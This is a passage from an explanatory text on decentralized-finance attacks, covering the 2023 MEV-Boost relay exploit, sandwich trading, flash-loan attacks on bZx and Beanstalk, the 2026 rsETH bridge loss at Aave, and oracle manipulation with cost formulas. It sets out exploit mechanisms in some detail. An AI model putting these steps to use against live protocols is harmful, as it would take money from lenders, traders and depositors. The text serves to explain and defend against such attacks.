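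Ethereum's core protocol originally had no such auction, so Flashbots, a research and development organization, built one outside it. MEV-Boost, the resulting software, came into use in September 2022. Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* and the Flashbots documents describe the process as follows:

1. Searchers find profitable trades and send them to builders in bundles, which are lists of transactions to run in a fixed order. A sandwich bundle contains the searcher's purchase, the victim's transaction copied from the mempool, and the searcher's sale.
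2. A builder combines bundles and other transactions into a full block and submits it to a relay, along with a payment for the validator.
3. The relay checks the block and the payment. It sends the validator only the amount of the payment and the block's header, a short cryptographic summary that fixes the contents without revealing them.
4. The validator signs the header that comes with the highest payment and returns it.
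5. The relay publishes the full block and gives the validator a copy.

The validator signs the block's header before seeing the contents. If it could read the block first, it could copy the searcher's trades into its own block and pay nobody. Builders would then deal only with validators they trusted, most likely the big pools, which would defeat the auction's purpose. The signature commits the validator because signing a second header for the same 12-second slot, an offense called equivocation, is punished by slashing: the network destroys part of the validator's deposit and expels it.

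By the time of the exploit, about 90 percent of validators used MEV-Boost, according to the indictment as summarized in *Defendants’ Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024). *Time to Bribe* (2023) counted 160,000 ETH in payments to validators over eight months. The smallest 90 percent of payments made up only 39 percent of the total, so a validator's income depended heavily on whether its turn came at a lucrative moment. Ethereum's documentation credits Flashbots' earlier auction with lowering fees for ordinary users by moving bots' bidding wars off the public network.

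None of this stops sandwiching. A bundle makes it safer for the searcher, because a builder who keeps to the searcher's terms will leave out the searcher's purchase if the victim's trade can't follow it. Separating proposers from builders spreads the profits among validators but leaves the victims no better off.

It also requires a relay between builders and validators, who don't trust each other. The builder has to trust the relay not to leak or steal its block, and the validator has to trust that a block it hasn't seen is valid and pays what the relay promised. Flashbots' *Post mortem* (2023) calls the relay "a trusted third party", even though people use the network to avoid relying on one.

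Relays can also exclude transactions. In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. Flashbots, which had nearly 81 percent of the relay market, then kept transactions with the sanctioned addresses out of the blocks it relayed, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Is Not Under Attack*. These transactions could still reach the blockchain through another relay or a validator that built its own blocks, but they might have to wait.

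### The bait and the broken seal

On 16 March 2023, someone registered a new Ethereum validator with money that had passed through Aztec, a privacy service. Prosecutors later said that two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, had done this. A federal judge acquitted both of all charges in November 2026, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

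On 2 April, around the validator's turn to propose a block, eight bait trades appeared in the mempool. According to Flashbots, they had no slippage limit. Several bots prepared sandwiches around them and sent the bundles to a builder, which put them in a block and submitted it to the ultra sound relay.

The missing limit explains why the bots put so much money at risk. Suppose again that a pool holds 200,000 USDC and 100 ETH and charges no fees, and that a trader spends 10,000 USDC and will accept any amount of ETH. A sandwicher who first spends 10,000 USDC gains about 950 USDC, while one who first spends 2 million gains about 9,900, nearly everything the trader paid. In the second case, the trader is left with ETH worth about $82. The larger purchase is more profitable as long as the sandwicher can immediately sell the ETH back to the same pool.

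Suppose somebody else sells to the pool before the sandwicher can. The sandwicher's purchase has left the pool with 2.2 million USDC and only 9.09 ETH. The other seller puts in 90.91 ETH, worth about 182,000 USDC elsewhere, and receives 2 million USDC. The sandwicher is left holding ETH worth a tenth of what it cost. The bots risked this kind of loss in every trade, and only the promised transaction order protected them.

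At 23:29 UTC the validator returned a header to the relay with a genuine signature but false information that made the header invalid. The relay did not check for this. It tried to publish the block, the network's computers rejected it, and the relay sent the validator the block's contents anyway. The validator then built a different block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait trades with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought. The bots' money thus passed through the pools to the person who had set the bait.

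The relay's block would normally have had a head start over any replacement, but the relay had no valid block to publish, so the replacement faced no competing block.

In its press release on the indictment, *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*, the U.S. Department of Justice put the proceeds at about $25 million, taken in about 12 seconds. Flashbots estimated them at about $20 million. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Why the Falsified Fields Didn’t Matter* that prosecutors gave the trial court an example in which a bot paid $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba Inu tokens worth $8.25.

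The searchers appear to have treated their bundles as indivisible. But a sandwich cannot be one atomic transaction, because someone else signs the trade in the middle. The blockchain would accept the three transactions in a different order or with one missing. According to the indictment, the bots were coded so that their purchases would not run unless the bait trades came next. The defense replied that the purchases had run without the bait trades, which should have been impossible if the conditions worked as described. Whatever protection the bots had, it failed, leaving them reliant on the builder, the relay and the validator.

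### A penalty of about one ETH

The network slashed the validator because it had signed two conflicting headers for one slot. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, the initial penalty at the time was one thirty-second of the deposit, or at most 1 ETH. In Unchained (2023), Mudit Gupta, then head of security at the blockchain company Polygon, compared a profit of 25,000,000 with a penalty of 1,800 and said he would take that trade. He thought the system had been working only because of a gentlemen's agreement.

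A harsher penalty would have changed little. At the same price of about $1,800 per ETH, the full 32 ETH deposit was worth about $58,000. Paradigm, a cryptocurrency investment firm, acknowledged that even losing all of it might not deter a validator with a very large opportunity. Slashing mainly protects the blockchain's record, and its penalties grow when many validators offend together, so it was a poor defense against one validator stealing the contents of one valuable block. The initial penalty has become much smaller since the Electra upgrade, at about 0.0078 ETH for a validator with 32 ETH, according to the data service Rated.

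Flashbots fixed the software quickly. According to its timeline, somebody first described the attack publicly at 06:11 UTC on 3 April, and the relay's operators contacted Flashbots half an hour later. Flashbots released a patch at 10:06, less than eleven hours after the exploit. A patched relay has to publish the block successfully before it gives the validator the block's contents.

Developers noticed that a validator could also request a block too late in its turn, learn the contents and let the turn lapse, so relays stopped handing over blocks more than two seconds into a turn. This follow-up was more troublesome because relays could not tell a slow validator from a dishonest one. Honest validators with slow connections began to miss their turns, and the relays extended the cutoff to three seconds.

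According to Paradigm, developers released five patches in all, and the added checks made some blocks arrive too late for other validators to vote for them. In the worst hour, the network displaced 13 blocks, or 4.3 percent, about five times the normal rate. Developers then withdrew many of the changes. Most of Ethereum depended on the system they were changing, although it was officially optional.

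### Sandwichers as victims

The people who lost money had been trying to take nearly everything from what looked like a careless trader. Unchained noted that some users applauded the attacker. According to a brief by the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group that supported the defense, Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin said during the prosecution that anyone who accepts code as law has to regard both sides as "playing a fair game". Sandwich bots had been baited before. The defendants' memorandum cites a 2021 case in which a trader made $250,000 by "poisoning" them.

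Sandwichers usually argue that the victim's own order allowed the result, but that defense also applies to their own loss. The bots' purchases were valid orders too, and the pools paid out exactly what their formulas required. The bots' owners could answer that the signed header was meant to keep the block's contents sealed until the validator had committed to them, much as a sandwich victim appeals to the purpose of her slippage limit. In both cases, the software enforced only the rule's literal terms.

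A sandwicher uses ordering power that a builder openly sells, whereas the validator in this case obtained the block's contents by returning an invalid header. This threatened the arrangement that lets small validators receive blocks from strangers, so someone with no sympathy for the bots could still want the relay fixed. The patch that protected validators' access to the auction also made sandwiching safe for the bots again.

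### Moving the auction into Ethereum

Built-in proposer-builder separation would have the network do much of the relay's work. In the version described in Ethereum's documentation, each builder publishes a bid with a commitment to its block, the validator signs its choice of bid, and the chosen builder reveals the block's contents after seeing that signed choice. The validator receives the payment even if the contents never appear or are invalid, so it no longer needs a relay to vouch for them. The formal proposal, EIP-7732, adds a committee of validators that votes on whether the builder revealed the contents in time.

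Whether this would have stopped the 2023 exploit depends on the design. A contributor to the discussion of *Why enshrine Proposer-Builder Separation?* argued that it would, because the voting validators would refuse a block if they saw that its proposer had signed another. The thief would then lose part of the deposit and gain nothing. Paradigm warned that equivocation could still work against an early two-stage design. Much depends on whether the voters see the second signature in time, which an attacker would try to prevent.

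Inclusion lists are meant to limit builders' power to exclude transactions. In the version called FOCIL, a small committee of validators lists transactions its members have seen in the mempool. Other validators vote against a block that omits listed transactions when it has room for them. The builder may place the listed transactions anywhere in the block, so the list guarantees that a transaction is included but doesn't protect the price the trader gets. The list also covers only public transactions, so a trader who uses a private channel to avoid sandwich attacks gives up this protection against censorship.

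In 2025, Ethereum's developers chose built-in separation as a main feature of the Glamsterdam upgrade, which they then planned for 2026. In early 2026, they chose FOCIL for the following upgrade, Hegotá. Relays have remained important, and in November 2026 Reuters still described MEV-Boost as software that most validators use.

Even with both reforms, a builder would still decide the order of transactions in a block. A trade sent through the mempool with a loose slippage limit would be as easy to sandwich as before.

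### Encrypting trades until their order is fixed

An encrypted mempool would hide the contents of transactions from the builder while it orders them. Users encrypt their transactions before sending them. Each member of a committee holds a share of the decryption key, and a minimum number of members must combine their shares to use it. The members release their shares only after the block's order is final, and the network then decrypts and runs the transactions.

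The example pool shows why hiding a trade's direction is an effective defense against sandwiching. A sandwicher who spends 10,000 USDC just before a hidden trade of the same size gains about 950 USDC if that trade is a purchase and loses about 909 if it is a sale. With even odds, the average gain is only about 20 USDC, while a typical fee of 0.3 percent on each of the sandwicher's two trades would cost about 60.

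Users must trust that committee members won't collude in large enough numbers to read transactions early. Enough members must also stay online to decrypt the transactions. Such collusion might leave no public trace, which makes it harder to punish than a validator's double signature. Even when a transaction is encrypted, the sender's address, the fee or the size of the message may be enough to identify a bot that always trades in the same direction.

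Shutter, the best-known system of this kind, has offered encrypted submission on Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain, since 2024. Doing the same for all of Ethereum would be harder, because builders earn money by reading transactions and would have to bid for blocks they could not read. Encryption also does not prevent back-running in the next block, when the trade and its effect on the price are public.

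### One price for everyone in a batch

Batch auctions leave trades visible but make their sequence irrelevant. The exchange collects orders for a short period, then settles all trades between the same two assets at one price. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed this for stock exchanges in 2015 to end the race to trade a fraction of a second before everyone else.

Suppose two people each want to spend 10,000 USDC in the example pool. If their trades run in sequence, the first receives 4.76 ETH and the second 4.33. In a batch, their combined 20,000 USDC buys 9.09 ETH, and each receives 4.55. If a sandwicher adds a purchase and a sale of the same amount to the batch, both execute at the same price and the sandwicher gains nothing. If one participant wants to buy what another wants to sell, the exchange can match them directly without moving the pool's price.

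CoW Protocol, an exchange that works this way on Ethereum, relies on competing specialists called solvers to find the best settlement for each batch. Traders sign price limits that solvers cannot break, but they depend on competition among solvers for a better price. If a solver uses an outside pool, the settlement reaches that pool as an ordinary transaction, and somebody could sandwich the whole batch. Solvers often submit their settlements privately for this reason, which again requires trust in a private channel.

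Order still matters between batches. Someone who learns of a large purchase in the next batch can try to buy in the current one. Unless the exchange keeps orders hidden until a batch closes, whoever collects them has an advantage.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Order-fair consensus tries to prevent any single party from choosing the order of transactions. Each computer in the network records when it received each transaction, and the final order has to reflect these records. An obvious rule is that transaction A must run before transaction B if most computers received A first.

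Kelkar, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus*, showed that this rule can be impossible to follow. Messages take different times to reach different places, so three honest computers might receive three transactions in these orders:

| Computer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Computers 1 and 3 received A before B, computers 1 and 2 received B before C, and computers 2 and 3 received C before A. The rule therefore requires A to run before B, B before C, and C before A. This is impossible, so any sequence of the three transactions overrides at least one majority. Social choice theorists call this problem the Condorcet paradox, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who found it in elections.

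Loops can still occur when a larger majority is required. Suppose 100 computers receive the same 100 transactions in the same circular order, but each computer starts one place later than the one before it. For every neighboring pair on the circle, 99 computers agree on which came first, so the majority orderings form a loop. Requiring unanimity would rule out loops, because no single computer's list contains one. But a single dishonest or faulty computer could then remove the protection from any pair of transactions by reporting them in reverse.

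Kelkar and colleagues solve this by weakening the rule. If enough computers received A before B, A must enter the record no later than B, but the two may share a block. Transactions caught in a loop go into the same block, where the network treats them as tied. Their Aequitas protocols achieve this as long as enough computers are honest. But loops can grow as new transactions join them, so a transaction may wait a long time before the network can settle its block.

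Ties are also more harmful for trades than for payments. The network still has to run the tied transactions in some sequence, and in an automated market maker that sequence determines who gets the better price. An attacker could try to create a loop by sending transactions to different computers at chosen times, so that a victim's trade loses its place ahead of the attacker's. Settling the tied trades at one price, as a batch auction does, would remove most of the incentive for this attack.

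Even if arrival times were recorded perfectly, ordering transactions by arrival would favor whoever has the fastest connections. A bot that sees a trade early and is close to most of the network's computers can get its own transaction to them first, and the rule would then guarantee that transaction a place at the front. Layer-2 networks that process transactions roughly in order of arrival give some idea of the result. According to research that Mancino and Rezzoli cite, bots there compete more by submitting duplicates of the same trade than by offering higher fees, and trades account for more than 80 percent of failed transactions.

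## Combining contracts: flash loans and borrowed votes

Batch auctions and encrypted mempools make it harder to trade around someone else's pending transaction, but they don't limit what one person can do inside a single transaction, where the steps run in sequence and nobody else can act in between. Composability lets that one transaction use exchanges, lenders and voting systems that different teams built years apart.

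### Borrowing without credit

To take a flash loan, the borrower writes a contract that borrows money from a lending contract. The lending contract pays it out and then runs the borrower's contract, which can spend the money however the borrower has planned. The lending contract then checks whether the loan and the fee have been repaid. If they haven't, the atomic transaction fails, and the final record is as if the loan had never been made.

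The lender therefore doesn't need collateral, or even the borrower's name. Qin, Zhou and colleagues point out in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (2020) that the remaining risk is a flaw in the lending contract or the blockchain. A lender can offer its whole pool to one stranger, and in September 2020 the largest pool, on the lending platform Aave, held more than $1 billion. Fees are also low. Lehar and Parlour report 0.09 percent at Aave, 0.3 percent at Uniswap and practically nothing at the trading platform dYdX. A borrower whose plan fails loses only the processing fee.

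The lending platform Marble invented flash loans in July 2018. According to Lehar and Parlour, people borrowed about $500,000 a day through flash loans in early 2020 and $1.17 billion a day a year later, most commonly for arbitrage. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a trader borrowed 2.048 million USDC, bought another dollar-pegged token in one pool, sold it in another and kept 16,182 USDC. Flash loans let a trader with a good idea but no savings correct prices as well as a rich trader can.

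Flash loans also remove an attacker's need for capital, a protection that many developers had relied on, perhaps without noticing. In the earlier example of a pool with 200,000 USDC and 100 ETH, someone who spends another 200,000 USDC receives 50 ETH and raises the implied price from 2,000 to 8,000 USDC. Selling the ETH straight back restores the old price. With a trading fee of 0.3 percent, the round trip costs about 600 USDC, so the real barrier was having the 200,000 USDC, which a flash loan supplies. Any contract that reads the pool's price between the two trades gets 8,000. In the same way, a voting contract that counts tokens at the moment of the vote will count borrowed ones.

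### Two trades against bZx

In February 2020, two flash-loan trades took money from people who had lent through bZx, a platform for borrowing and betting on prices with borrowed money. Qin and colleagues reconstructed both trades from blockchain records.

On 15 February, a trader borrowed 10,000 ETH from dYdX. The trader deposited 5,500 ETH with Compound, another lending platform, and borrowed 112 WBTC, a token that represents bitcoin on Ethereum. The trader also sent 1,300 ETH to bZx as security for a bet that ETH would fall against bitcoin. To set up the bet, bZx's contract added 4,338 ETH of its lenders' money and spent the full 5,638 ETH on WBTC at Uniswap.

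The Uniswap pool held 2,818 ETH and 77 WBTC. The order was so large for the pool that it bought just 51 WBTC, at about 110 ETH each instead of the usual 37. The trader then sold the 112 WBTC from Compound to the same pool at the inflated price, repaid dYdX and had 71 ETH left. Over the next two days, the trader bought 112 WBTC at ordinary prices, repaid Compound and recovered the 5,500 ETH deposit. The trader gained 1,194 ETH in total, while bZx's lenders lost 2,331 ETH. Most of the difference was available to whoever corrected the Uniswap price.

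dYdX got its money back, Compound's loan had enough collateral throughout, and Uniswap's pool followed its formula. Only bZx's design depended on something that turned out to be false, namely that the WBTC it bought would be worth nearly as much as the ETH it spent. The developers had written a check to reject positions that started out with a loss larger than the security, but the code did not call it properly. So this incident was partly a plain coding error.

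The trade on 18 February relied less on faulty code. A trader took a flash loan of 7,500 ETH from bZx itself and spent 900 ETH of it on sUSD, a dollar token, on two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. This raised the price of sUSD there to about two and a half times its normal level. The trader bought more sUSD elsewhere at the normal price, then offered all 1.1 million sUSD to bZx as collateral. bZx's contract valued the sUSD at the inflated prices on the two exchanges, so it lent 6,799 ETH against collateral worth about 4,100 ETH. The trader repaid the flash loan, left the second loan unpaid and gained 2,381 ETH.

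Qin and colleagues value the two gains at about $350,000 and $635,000, but at the ETH prices they quote, the gains come to $316,000 and $674,000. The processing fees for the two flash-loan transactions were $132 and $119.

In general, they found that developers had worked hard to secure individual contracts but had hardly tried to secure whole protocols against combinations of this kind. They regard flash loans as an accelerator, since a wealthy trader could have done the same without one. They do not call flash loans good or bad in themselves, but suggest two signs of malicious use: the borrower profits from a distortion created within the transaction, and the profit comes from other participants. Ordinary arbitrage lacks the first sign because the price gap existed before the transaction.

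Larger cases soon followed. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists losses of $24 million at Harvest Finance in October 2020 and $130 million at Cream Finance a year later. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the difficulty of 541 exploits from 2020 to 2026. The model placed 47 percent in a category for multi-step operations such as flash loans, and 11 percent in one for complex chains across several protocols.

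### Safe alone, unsafe together

Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, offer a formal test for whether it is safe to add a contract to a system. They start from MEV, the most that a block's producer can gain, and ask how much it grows when the new contract arrives. Let P be the producer, s the state of the blockchain beforehand, and s′ the state after someone adds the contract. The contract is ε-composable if

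MEV(P, s′) ≤ (1 + ε) · MEV(P, s)

If ε is 0, the contract must not increase the amount P can extract, and if ε is 0.1, it may increase that amount by up to 10 percent. "Composable" here means economically safe to add, a much stronger property than being able to call other contracts.

Their main example is a contract that holds 100 ETH and accepts a single 100 ETH bet on a price. The bettor collects all 200 ETH if, at any time before a deadline, a certain Uniswap pool holds more ETH than BBT, a token invented for the example. The pool is an ordinary exchange, and the bet looks fair enough if nobody controls the price.

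Now suppose the pool holds 900 ETH and 1,000 BBT. Under the constant-product rule, ETH outnumbers BBT once buyers have paid in about 49 ETH. A block producer who sees pending purchases worth 60 ETH, along with enough pending sales to offset them, can place the bet, run all the purchases, collect the winnings and only then run the sales. The price ends up roughly where it began, and the producer is 100 ETH richer. If buyers and the producer could muster only 40 ETH for purchases, adding the betting contract would be harmless. (Babel and colleagues treat the pair as safe up to 100 ETH, the gap between the two balances, but this overlooks the BBT that each purchase removes.)

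The same two contracts can therefore be safe at one time and unsafe at another. Their safety also depends on what P may do. With a flash loan, anyone could place the bet, push up the price, collect the payout and sell back within one transaction, without waiting for other people's trades.

Oddly, two identical Uniswap pools fail the test whenever their prices differ, because the gap allows ordinary arbitrage, though few people would call a second exchange a threat. The definition measures how much someone can extract, not whether anyone has reason to object. It is also proportional, so a contract that adds $100,000 of harm passes easily in a system where $10 million could already be extracted.

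Even so, it puts a common worry in precise terms. A new contract can make an existing one unsafe without changing any of its code. Babel and colleagues conclude that the security of developers' contracts "may in fact be out of their hands".

They also built a tool that searches for profitable sequences of transactions, or proves that a given set of contracts and transactions allows none. In one test, they assumed that MakerDAO, a lending protocol with its own price feeds, took its prices from Uniswap instead. Across 20 blocks with large liquidations, the change would have let block producers extract $542,827. But exhaustive searches quickly become impractical. Nine trades can already run in 362,880 different orders, and the tool completely searched only blocks with nine or fewer relevant trades.

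The tool worked out how to win a vote, too. Babel and colleagues gave it a flash lender, a contract that counts votes according to current holdings, and a bet that pays if the vote passes. If y votes are in favor, z are against and someone can borrow x more, the condition for success is

x > z − y

With 300 votes in favor and 500 against, anyone who can borrow 201 wins.

### A majority for one transaction

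The Beanstalk protocol issued Bean, a token meant to trade at one dollar without collateral. People who deposited Beans or certain other assets received Stalk, which gave them votes on changes to the protocol. A successful proposal could do anything, including move the deposits. Anyone with 0.1 percent of the Stalk could make a proposal. An emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority enact a proposal after 24 hours, sooner than a normal vote allowed.

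On 16 April 2022, someone who had recently deposited about 212,000 Beans made two proposals. At Beanstalk's town hall after the attack, the protocol's creators said that both had seemed to donate 250,000 Beans to Ukraine. Only one had readable code that identified it as a donation, and they took the other for a duplicate. No outsider had made a proposal without the development team's knowledge before, which the creators found strange, but they "didn't think much of it", according to the notes of the meeting.

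A little over 24 hours later, the proposer took a flash loan of about $1 billion, deposited assets in Beanstalk and received 67 percent of all Stalk. In the same transaction, the proposer enacted the hidden proposal, took the protocol's assets and repaid the loan.

If existing users hold S votes, a newcomer who wants a two-thirds majority needs b new votes such that b / (S + b) is at least 2/3, which means b must be at least 2S. The newcomer has to deposit at least twice as much voting power as everyone else combined. Hardly anybody would tie up that much money for a day, but with a flash loan the attacker needed it only for an instant.

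Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that about $77 million in assets other than Beans was stolen. The more widely quoted figure of $182 million is larger mainly because it includes the Beans at their value before the attack. Afterwards, a Bean traded at about 6.5 cents, according to Fortune (2022), and the developers offered the attacker 10 percent as a reward for returning the rest.

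Under Beanstalk's rules, its users had agreed to give their money away. The proposer held enough Stalk, the proposal was public for the required time, and it received more than two thirds of the votes. The creators said that the emergency procedure had been in the code and the white paper since launch, so a careful depositor could have known about it. They still called the exploit a crime, with "no doubt".

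Their position is reasonable. A supermajority is good evidence that a change suits a group when the voters will live with the result, but the attacker's stake disappeared when the transaction ended. The other depositors also had no chance to respond to the new majority, because the attacker acquired it, voted and emptied the protocol in one step. The day's notice was supposed to let them object beforehand, but they were told about a donation. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) explains that the proposal hid its real function by using a technique for routing calls to other code.

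An audit by Omniscia did not prevent this. The Paypers reports that Omniscia said it had finished its work before the code contained the weakness. The creators replied that Omniscia had reviewed the exploited function.

A majority that owns its votes can cause similar trouble. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) surveys attacks on decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, which manage shared assets by token vote. It notes that many DAOs have holders large enough to take control, and that a coalition has the most to gain when the treasury is worth more than the votes needed to seize it. DigixDAO's holders voted to dissolve it and pay out its ETH, but everyone received a share in proportion to their tokens. The same voting rule may also allow a majority to pay only itself. Keeping out flash loans therefore protects the minority only from people who hold their tokens temporarily.

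### Delaying the vote or the result

Beanstalk already had a delay between proposal and vote, but stopping a flash loan attack requires a delay between acquiring votes and using them. One method is to count only the tokens each account held at an earlier block. A flash borrower repays the loan within the same transaction, so no earlier block shows the borrowed tokens in their account.

The same precaution helps with giveaways. In 2022, a contract distributed ApeCoin, a new token, to whoever currently held certain collectible tokens. Someone used a flash loan to obtain collectibles from a shared vault, claimed about $1.1 million of ApeCoin and returned them. With a snapshot taken beforehand, the ApeCoin would have gone to the earlier holders.

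Snapshots have drawbacks, however. People who buy tokens after the snapshot can't vote on a decision that affects them, while people who have since sold can. An attacker can also buy tokens or take an ordinary loan before the snapshot, though this costs more than a flash loan and risks a fall in the token's price. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) proposes giving more weight to tokens that voters have held for longer. This makes a last-minute purchase less useful, but people must leave their money in place to keep their influence.

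Another option is to wait after a vote before carrying out the result, so that people who dislike it can withdraw. This protects minorities from real majorities as well, if they understand the proposal and can get their money out in time. The delay also slows urgent repairs, which were the reason for Beanstalk's emergency procedure.

After the attack, Beanstalk's creators used the owner powers they had kept to pause the contract and remove its voting system. The project later moved control to a wallet that needs signatures from several people. An attacker cannot use a flash loan to outvote these signers, but depositors have to trust them.

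### From one bridge to many lenders

A protocol can also cause losses for people who have never used it. Kelp issues rsETH, a token backed by staked ETH. Its bridge locks rsETH on Ethereum and issues matching copies on other networks. On 18 April 2026, an attacker sent the bridge a forged notice that someone had given up copies on another network. The bridge required confirmation from only one verifier and released 116,500 rsETH, which the research firm Delphi Digital values at $292 million.

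The attack was a simple theft until the attacker deposited 89,567 rsETH with Aave on Ethereum and on Arbitrum, a layer-2 network, and borrowed about $193 million, almost all of it in WETH, a token form of ETH. Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026) says that its contracts worked as designed throughout. They accepted collateral of a type Aave had approved, at the approved price. The loans put WETH lenders at risk, and many of them had probably never thought about Kelp's bridge.

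Aave's emergency team began freezing rsETH about 85 minutes after the theft. According to Delphi Digital, depositors then rushed to withdraw, and within hours Aave's main WETH pools and those for three large dollar tokens had no idle money left to pay out.

The size of the loss depended on a decision that belonged to Kelp. If all rsETH shared it equally, each token would lose about 15 percent of its value. If it fell only on the copies outside Ethereum, they would lose about 74 percent. Aave modeled the effect on every loan backed by rsETH, including those of ordinary borrowers:

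| | Loss shared by all rsETH | Loss limited to other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Debt without collateral to cover it | $123.7 million | $230.1 million |
| Share of WETH deposits lost, Ethereum | 1.54% | 0% |
| Share lost, Arbitrum | 3.11% | 26.67% |
| Share lost, Mantle | 9.54% | 71.45% |

Sharing the loss widely would nearly halve the uncovered debt, because most borrowers' collateral was worth a little more than their loans and could absorb a small fall in price. Mantle, a network with a small WETH pool, would be the worst affected in either case.

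Aave also had a reserve of about $54 million, supplied by volunteers who earned rewards for covering losses on Ethereum. Within two days, the owners of about 80 percent of it had given notice that they would withdraw. The incident report recommended freezing the reserve to prevent the withdrawals.

*When the Peg Breaks* (2026) reports that on 6 May a governance vote overrode the normal price of rsETH in the lending pools, setting it lower so that the pools could seize the attacker's collateral. The seized tokens were either used to restore the backing of the copies on other networks or destroyed. None of the debt was repaid and no WETH went back to the pools, so any compensation for lenders had to come from elsewhere. In April, Aave had reported a treasury of $181 million and provisional offers of help from other parties.

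### What separate markets protect

Twelve of Aave's 23 markets did not accept rsETH and had no direct losses from it. Isolated lending markets take this separation further by giving each type of collateral its own pool. Lenders who distrust rsETH can avoid the pool that accepts it, so those who join have at least had the chance to consider the risk they are consenting to.

Separating pools also concentrates losses. In Aave's first scenario, the Ethereum pool would lose 39,571 of its 2.58 million WETH, so each lender would lose little. The same loss would use up most of Mantle's pool of 46,946 WETH. Splitting one large pool into many small ones also leaves less available to any single borrower, and money in one pool can't meet withdrawals from another.

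An incident in March 2026 shows some of the benefit of separate pools. *When the Peg Breaks* reports that an attacker created new units of the stablecoin USR and used them to borrow $9.07 million from several lending markets. Two of these markets still counted USR at its full value, and the limits on how much lenders' money could flow into them were too high to have any effect. Lenders lost $8.55 million of principal, far less than the $108.3 million fall in the value of USR and a related token, though separate pools may explain only part of the difference.

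When Stream Finance failed in November 2025, it disclosed a loss of about $93 million, and its dollar token, xUSD, fell to $0.27, The Defiant reported. Lenders had about $285 million in loans to Stream or against its tokens, much of it through Euler, Silo and Morpho, which offer separate lending markets. The Defiant later reported that several of these markets had accepted xUSD as collateral, so they were exposed to the same token.

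Many lenders had given their money to managers, who chose these markets for them and spread the money across several in search of higher returns. According to ForkLog, one manager, TelosC, accounted for $123.6 million of the exposure. The contracts kept each pool's money separate, as promised, but a manager can still put a lender's money into several pools that rely on the same collateral.

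## Manipulating the prices and facts that contracts read

A lending contract values collateral by multiplying an amount by a price. It can check the amount on the blockchain, but it gets the price from an oracle and applies its rules to whatever number it receives. If the price is wrong, the contract can issue a loan that satisfies every rule even though the collateral is worth less than the debt, as in the second trade against bZx.

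The blockchain's record is enough to check a trade, but it doesn't show what ETH costs on an outside exchange or whether two governments have signed an agreement. For such facts, a contract is only as reliable as its source. Developers call this the oracle problem.

### What it takes to move a price

The simplest price oracle reads the current ratio of assets in one automated market maker's pool. Suppose the pool holds x USDC and an attacker wants to multiply the price of ETH by m. Under the constant-product rule, and ignoring fees, the attacker has to spend x(√m − 1) USDC on ETH. An attacker who can sell the ETH straight back loses only the fees. If other traders correct the price first, the attacker has overpaid for the ETH and loses

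C(m) = x(√m + 1/√m − 2)

The table applies this formula to the earlier example pool of 200,000 USDC and 100 ETH, and compares four common kinds of oracle.

| Source of the price | Cost of doubling it | How old it can be |
|---|---|---|
| One pool's current price | About 24,300 USDC, or only the fees if the attacker can sell straight back | As old as the last trade |
| 30-minute average of one pool | About 2.07 million USDC for a spike lasting one block | Reflects a sudden change fully only after 30 minutes |
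| Median of three such pools | About 48,500 USDC, to move two of them | As old as the last trade in the middle pool |
| Network of reporters | The cost of corrupting most reporters, or of moving the markets they watch | As old as the last report |

The cost of manipulation is proportional to the amount in the pool, which suppliers can withdraw at any time. *Exploring Price Accuracy on Uniswap V3 in Times of Distress* (2022) examined pools for UST, a dollar token that collapsed in May 2022. In one pool, three positions that made up three quarters of the liquidity had been withdrawn by midday on 9 May. In a constant-product pool, a withdrawal of that size would cut the cost of manipulation by three quarters. The UST pools also stopped trading during the crash, so their last prices became outdated.

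A time-weighted average price makes a brief distortion much more expensive. A 30-minute average on Ethereum covers 150 blocks, so an attacker who distorts the price for one block has to multiply it by 151 to double the average. This protection is weaker against a validator who proposes two blocks in a row and can sell back before anyone else trades. Newer versions of Uniswap average the logarithm of the price instead, and no realistic one-block spike could double the resulting average price. But every average lags a real crash. If ETH fell instantly from 2,000 to 1,000 USDC, a simple 30-minute average would still be 1,500 USDC 15 minutes later.

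The median of three prices ignores one extreme price, but adding venues helps only to the extent that their prices are expensive to move. The median of two prices is their average, so a single false quote can raise it without limit. Some oracles instead weight each trade by its size. This works well in a busy market, but if nobody else is trading, the attacker's trade alone sets the price. Asymmetric Research (2026) describes Pragma, an oracle network that offers median, time-weighted and volume-weighted prices and lets each protocol choose among them.

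In a reporting network, independent operators collect prices from exchanges and sign reports, and a contract typically takes the median. Some networks publish a new price when the market has moved by a set amount, such as the 0.5 percent for bitcoin mentioned in CoinLab's *DeFi price oracles explained*. Others let users submit a recent signed price with their own transactions, so a user may be able to choose a price from a favorable moment unless the contract rejects all but the newest prices. Corrupting most of the operators may be hard, but an attacker can instead distort prices by trading on the exchanges they watch, and honest operators will then report the distorted prices.

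### When a false price pays

Manipulation pays when what the false price unlocks is worth more than it costs to produce. For a loan, let q be the amount of collateral, p its true price and m the factor by which the oracle overstates it. The contract lends up to a fraction λ of the reported value and has L available to lend. An attacker who borrows as much as possible and abandons the collateral comes out ahead if

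min(λ·m·p·q, L) − p·q − C(m) > 0

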